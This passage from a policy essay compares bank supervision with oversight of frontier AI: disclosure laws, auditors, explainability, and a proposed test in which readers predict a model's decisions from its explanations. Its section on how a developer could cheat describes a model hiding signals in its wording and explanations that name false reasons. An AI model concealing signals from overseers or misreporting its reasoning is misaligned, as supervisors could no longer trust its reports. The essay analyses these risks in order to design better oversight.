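A model's grounds may not fit human concepts, which weakens the case for written reasons more than any other difference between banking and advanced AI. A score can depend on combinations of hundreds of features that have no names. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. An accurate account of such a score might therefore be too long to understand, and shortening it enough to be readable would omit most of what mattered. The analyst Bosma watched could eventually put her hunch into words, but a model's grounds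 may not always be that simple.

### What developers must write now

SB 53 mostly requires documents. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

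When such a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders took part. It must also send California confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These provisions give the state some reasons and summaries of test results, but they don't give officials access to the models or set a maximum level of risk.

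The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The ban is more useful against specific claims, because vague ones such as "we take biological risks seriously" are almost impossible to disprove. A claim such as "our model failed all 40 attempts to design a toxin" can be checked against the developer's test records. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, as long as a bank keeps the documents behind a SAR.

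The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, requires much more of its signatories. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a report for the Commission's AI Office explaining in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs.

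The second requirement could make the reasons testable. Suppose a company writes that its model is safe to release because users can't get past a filter on questions about pathogens, and that this reason would no longer hold if a skilled tester got past the filter in under ten hours. Somebody could then hire a tester to check. The café's bank, by contrast, doesn't have to say in its narrative what evidence would have changed its decision.

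The code also requires all relevant test results, an account of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Five is too few to reveal occasional bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, five samples will contain no bad run 59% of the time. With fifty samples, that falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

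Signatories must include reports from independent evaluators where these exist, or explain why they did not use any. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

As an exception, a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for releasing the model and any important changes in the wider risks, but it need not include the test results. Officials may therefore have an argument for the model's safety without the data to check it for up to three weeks after a release.

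Both sets of rules mainly require the company to explain why it considered a model safe enough to release, and neither generally requires it to explain why the model made a particular decision. The equivalent in banking would be requiring a bank to justify installing its monitoring software, but not the score of 0.91 that the software gave the café.

### Examiners inside the company

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

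The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the OCC stations examiners at the largest banks it supervises. The evaluators would test models before anyone used them, even internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also require documents, including safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

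In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for overseeing those companies. The senator introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

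The FRONTIER Act depends more on documents and private audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which required model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

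Supporters of private auditors think the government isn't ready to do the testing. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, argues that adequate tests do not yet exist and that someone has to develop them quickly. It concedes that nobody can say when a company has tested a model enough to call it safe. That is a fair reason to want several organisations working on tests, but it also means a licensed auditor could not know when to approve a model.

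The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a proposed federal framework. It objects that there are no agreed ways to measure dangers such as loss of control, and that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop these measures with the companies it was measuring. Käll's account of how large Nordic and Baltic banks influenced their supervisors supports this concern. But CAISI could hardly develop good tests without the companies' expertise, so it would need outside experts as well to limit the companies' influence.

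Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They argue that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. But U.S. Bank's managers ignored warnings from both their own staff and the OCC, so an evaluator inside an AI company would need the power to delay a release as well as access to the company.

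Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has set an earlier deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire external safety auditors. The scope of the audits will matter more than their timing. If the auditors only confirm that a developer followed its own framework, they will be doing what bank examiners do when they check a bank's procedures without assessing its judgement.

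### How bank supervisors view opaque models

In *Managing explanations*, a staff paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed five countries' rules on banks' models. They found that most of the rules imply that a bank should be able to explain its models, but few say so directly. The paper does not state the institution's official position.

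Banks must manage their riskiest models most strictly, and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier. Supervisors therefore demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Countries have different rules for models that banks buy from other companies. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such a model unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it, whereas the American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on comparisons and on tests with altered inputs.

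Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't treat explanation tools as a solution. The tools can misdescribe the model, give very different answers after a small change in the data, or produce plausible but misleading explanations. There is also no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

One proposal would let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, sometimes with outside testers, and keep people involved in the model's decisions. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme conditions. The 2026 American guidance moved in the same direction by accepting benchmarking in place of a full examination of the theory behind some models.

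For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests limiting the damage a mistake could do. A bank might use an opaque model only for certain loans, and the model could not lower the bank's required capital below a set floor. This approach would transfer easily to other systems. A supervisor could let a model close alerts involving small sums but require an analyst to approve the rest, however convincing the model's explanations were.

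Trading explanation for performance makes sense when a bank can measure performance, as it can in lending but rarely in anti-money-laundering work. An AI developer may have no serious failures to measure it by. The safeguards also have to exist. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. Nearly two-thirds would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better, yet 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products and governance tools, so they had an interest in finding such a gap.

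Supervisors would also need staff who can assess what banks send them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that even models designed to be easy to interpret can be hard to understand.

### Predicting 100 unseen decisions

A supervisor could measure whether explanations are useful without settling what a correct explanation is. Suppose a bank's model decides which customers to report. The supervisor gives two groups of readers the same 200 past files with the model's decisions, and gives one group the model's explanations as well. Both groups then predict what the model will do with 100 new files. Neither group sees explanations for the new files, because those would reveal the model's decisions.

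Suppose the readers without explanations predict 62 of the 100 decisions correctly. If those with explanations get 85, they have learned a lot about how the model decides, but if they get only 64, the explanations seem to have taught them little. The model should report about half of the new files, because if it cleared 62 of them, a reader could score 62 by predicting that it would clear every file.

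The table shows how much chance could affect these results, assuming each compares two groups of 100 predictions. The last column shows how many predictions each group would need for the supervisor to detect a true rise of that size four times out of five.

| Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Range for the true rise (95% confidence) | Predictions needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
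| 62 | 64 | −11 to +15 points | about 9,100 |
| 62 | 72 | −3 to +23 points | about 340 |
| 62 | 85 | +11 to +35 points | about 54 |

A score of 85 is therefore convincing, but a score of 64 doesn't prove that the explanations are useless. Real results might well fall between the two. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested removed 11% to 37% of readers' errors, which would raise a score of 62 to between 66 and 76. Their task was easier in one respect, because each reader saw an explanation of a nearly identical case.

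The calculation also assumes that every prediction is independent. If one reader in each group makes all 100 predictions, a difference between the groups may only mean that one reader is cleverer than the other, so the supervisor needs many readers as well as many files. Forty people working two days each would spend 640 hours and make 2,000 predictions per group. Under ideal conditions, that would be enough to detect a rise of about four points, but in practice the rise would have to be somewhat larger. By FinCEN's estimate, banks spend the same time on about 320 SARs.

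Language models could read the explanations for much less money, as they did for Mayne and colleagues. But a model might understand explanations that an examiner could not follow, so a supervisor has to test her own staff to find out whether they can oversee the system.

The average can also hide the most serious failures. If 95 of the 100 files are routine and five involve serious crime, a reader could score 95 while misjudging all five. The supervisor should include a higher share of dangerous cases than would occur naturally and score them separately.

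She could also have one group predict the new decisions twice, before and after reading the explanations of the old ones. A rise from 62 to 64 correct predictions might mean that the explanations corrected two predictions, or that they corrected twelve and made ten others wrong. The second result would be a reason to warn examiners against relying on the explanations.

The EU code already gives the AI Office much of what it needs to run a version of this test. The test could not work for release decisions, because a company releases only a few models a year. But the AI Office can ask for a large number of random inputs and outputs from a company's evaluations. It could then show readers the inputs and see whether those who had studied the company's report predicted the model's outputs better than those who had not.

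### How a developer could cheat

Boilerplate would not help a company pass, because a phrase that fits every decision doesn't help anyone predict the next one. A company might try to pick easy files, so the supervisor should choose them after the company has handed over its explanations. The company could also make its explanations look more valuable by giving readers very little other information. Deciding in advance what both groups receive would prevent this.

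A company could also train the model to hide signals in its wording, such as always beginning with "Overall" when a case was close. Language models acting as readers might detect the signal and score well without getting any information an official could use. Rewording the explanations before the readers get them would remove most such signals.

Even an honest explanation can pass a prediction test while naming the wrong reason. Suppose the model says it reported customers because they had recently moved house, when it had actually reacted to their new phones. People who move may often change phones, so readers who believe the explanation would still predict the model's decisions quite well. The supervisor can catch this by adding files in which a customer has moved but kept the same phone, or changed phones without moving. A bank's analysts would notice that they had seen the customer before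 if she asked them to decide such altered files.

A company could also make the model itself easier to predict. That would often be an improvement, unless it made the model worse at finding criminals or predictable only during tests, so the supervisor should also measure the model's results.

### Why not test results alone?

Where mistakes are common and somebody can establish the right answer, a supervisor should care more about results than explanations. A model that misses few criminals is better than one that misses many, even if its explanations are worse. U.S. Bank's staff found their faulty cut-off without needing an explanation of how the software worked.

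Test results are much less informative about rare failures. A widely used model could complete 10,000 tasks in minutes, so a disastrous failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks could happen often. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss it about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the model's real work.

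Explanations can help testers decide where to look. If the café's bank knew that its model depended heavily on new phones, it could investigate 500 customers who had kept their old ones. It would probably learn more from them than from 500 chosen at random. The conditions that the EU code requires companies to name help in the same way, because each describes a situation that testers can try to create.

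A written argument also shows what the tests were meant to establish. If a developer claims that its model can't copy itself to another computer, an auditor can judge whether the tests gave the model a realistic chance to do so, even though the Washington Examiner article is right that nobody knows how much testing is enough in general. With only a list of scores, the auditor would have to guess why the developer had chosen those tests.

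### Reasons that fail the prediction test

If a large test confirms that the explanations add almost nothing, the best case for still requiring reasons is the effect on the people who write them. A manager's signed, dated justification for releasing a model could later be evidence against her, as internal warnings were at U.S. Bank. California's ban on false statements also depends on developers having to make statements. The experiments on accountability suggest that staff may also think more carefully if they have to write out the arguments before deciding, even if no official learns anything from the result.

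That case is much weaker for explanations that a model writes about its own decisions. The government can't fine a model, and having the model write an explanation doesn't make any employee think harder about the decision. People refused a loan would still need reasons so that they could correct wrong information about themselves, but the lender would have to get those reasons by testing the model rather than asking it.

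For other decisions, a supervisor could stop requiring a finished explanation and instead require a log of the input, the exact model version, its settings and any reasoning text. Someone could then rerun the café's case years later, with better tools, and find out about the phone. Dropping the explanation would also avoid the risk that investigators are swayed by text known to be uninformative. Gerlings and Constantiou found that a bare priority label can sway an investigator, and a fluent paragraph could be even more persuasive.
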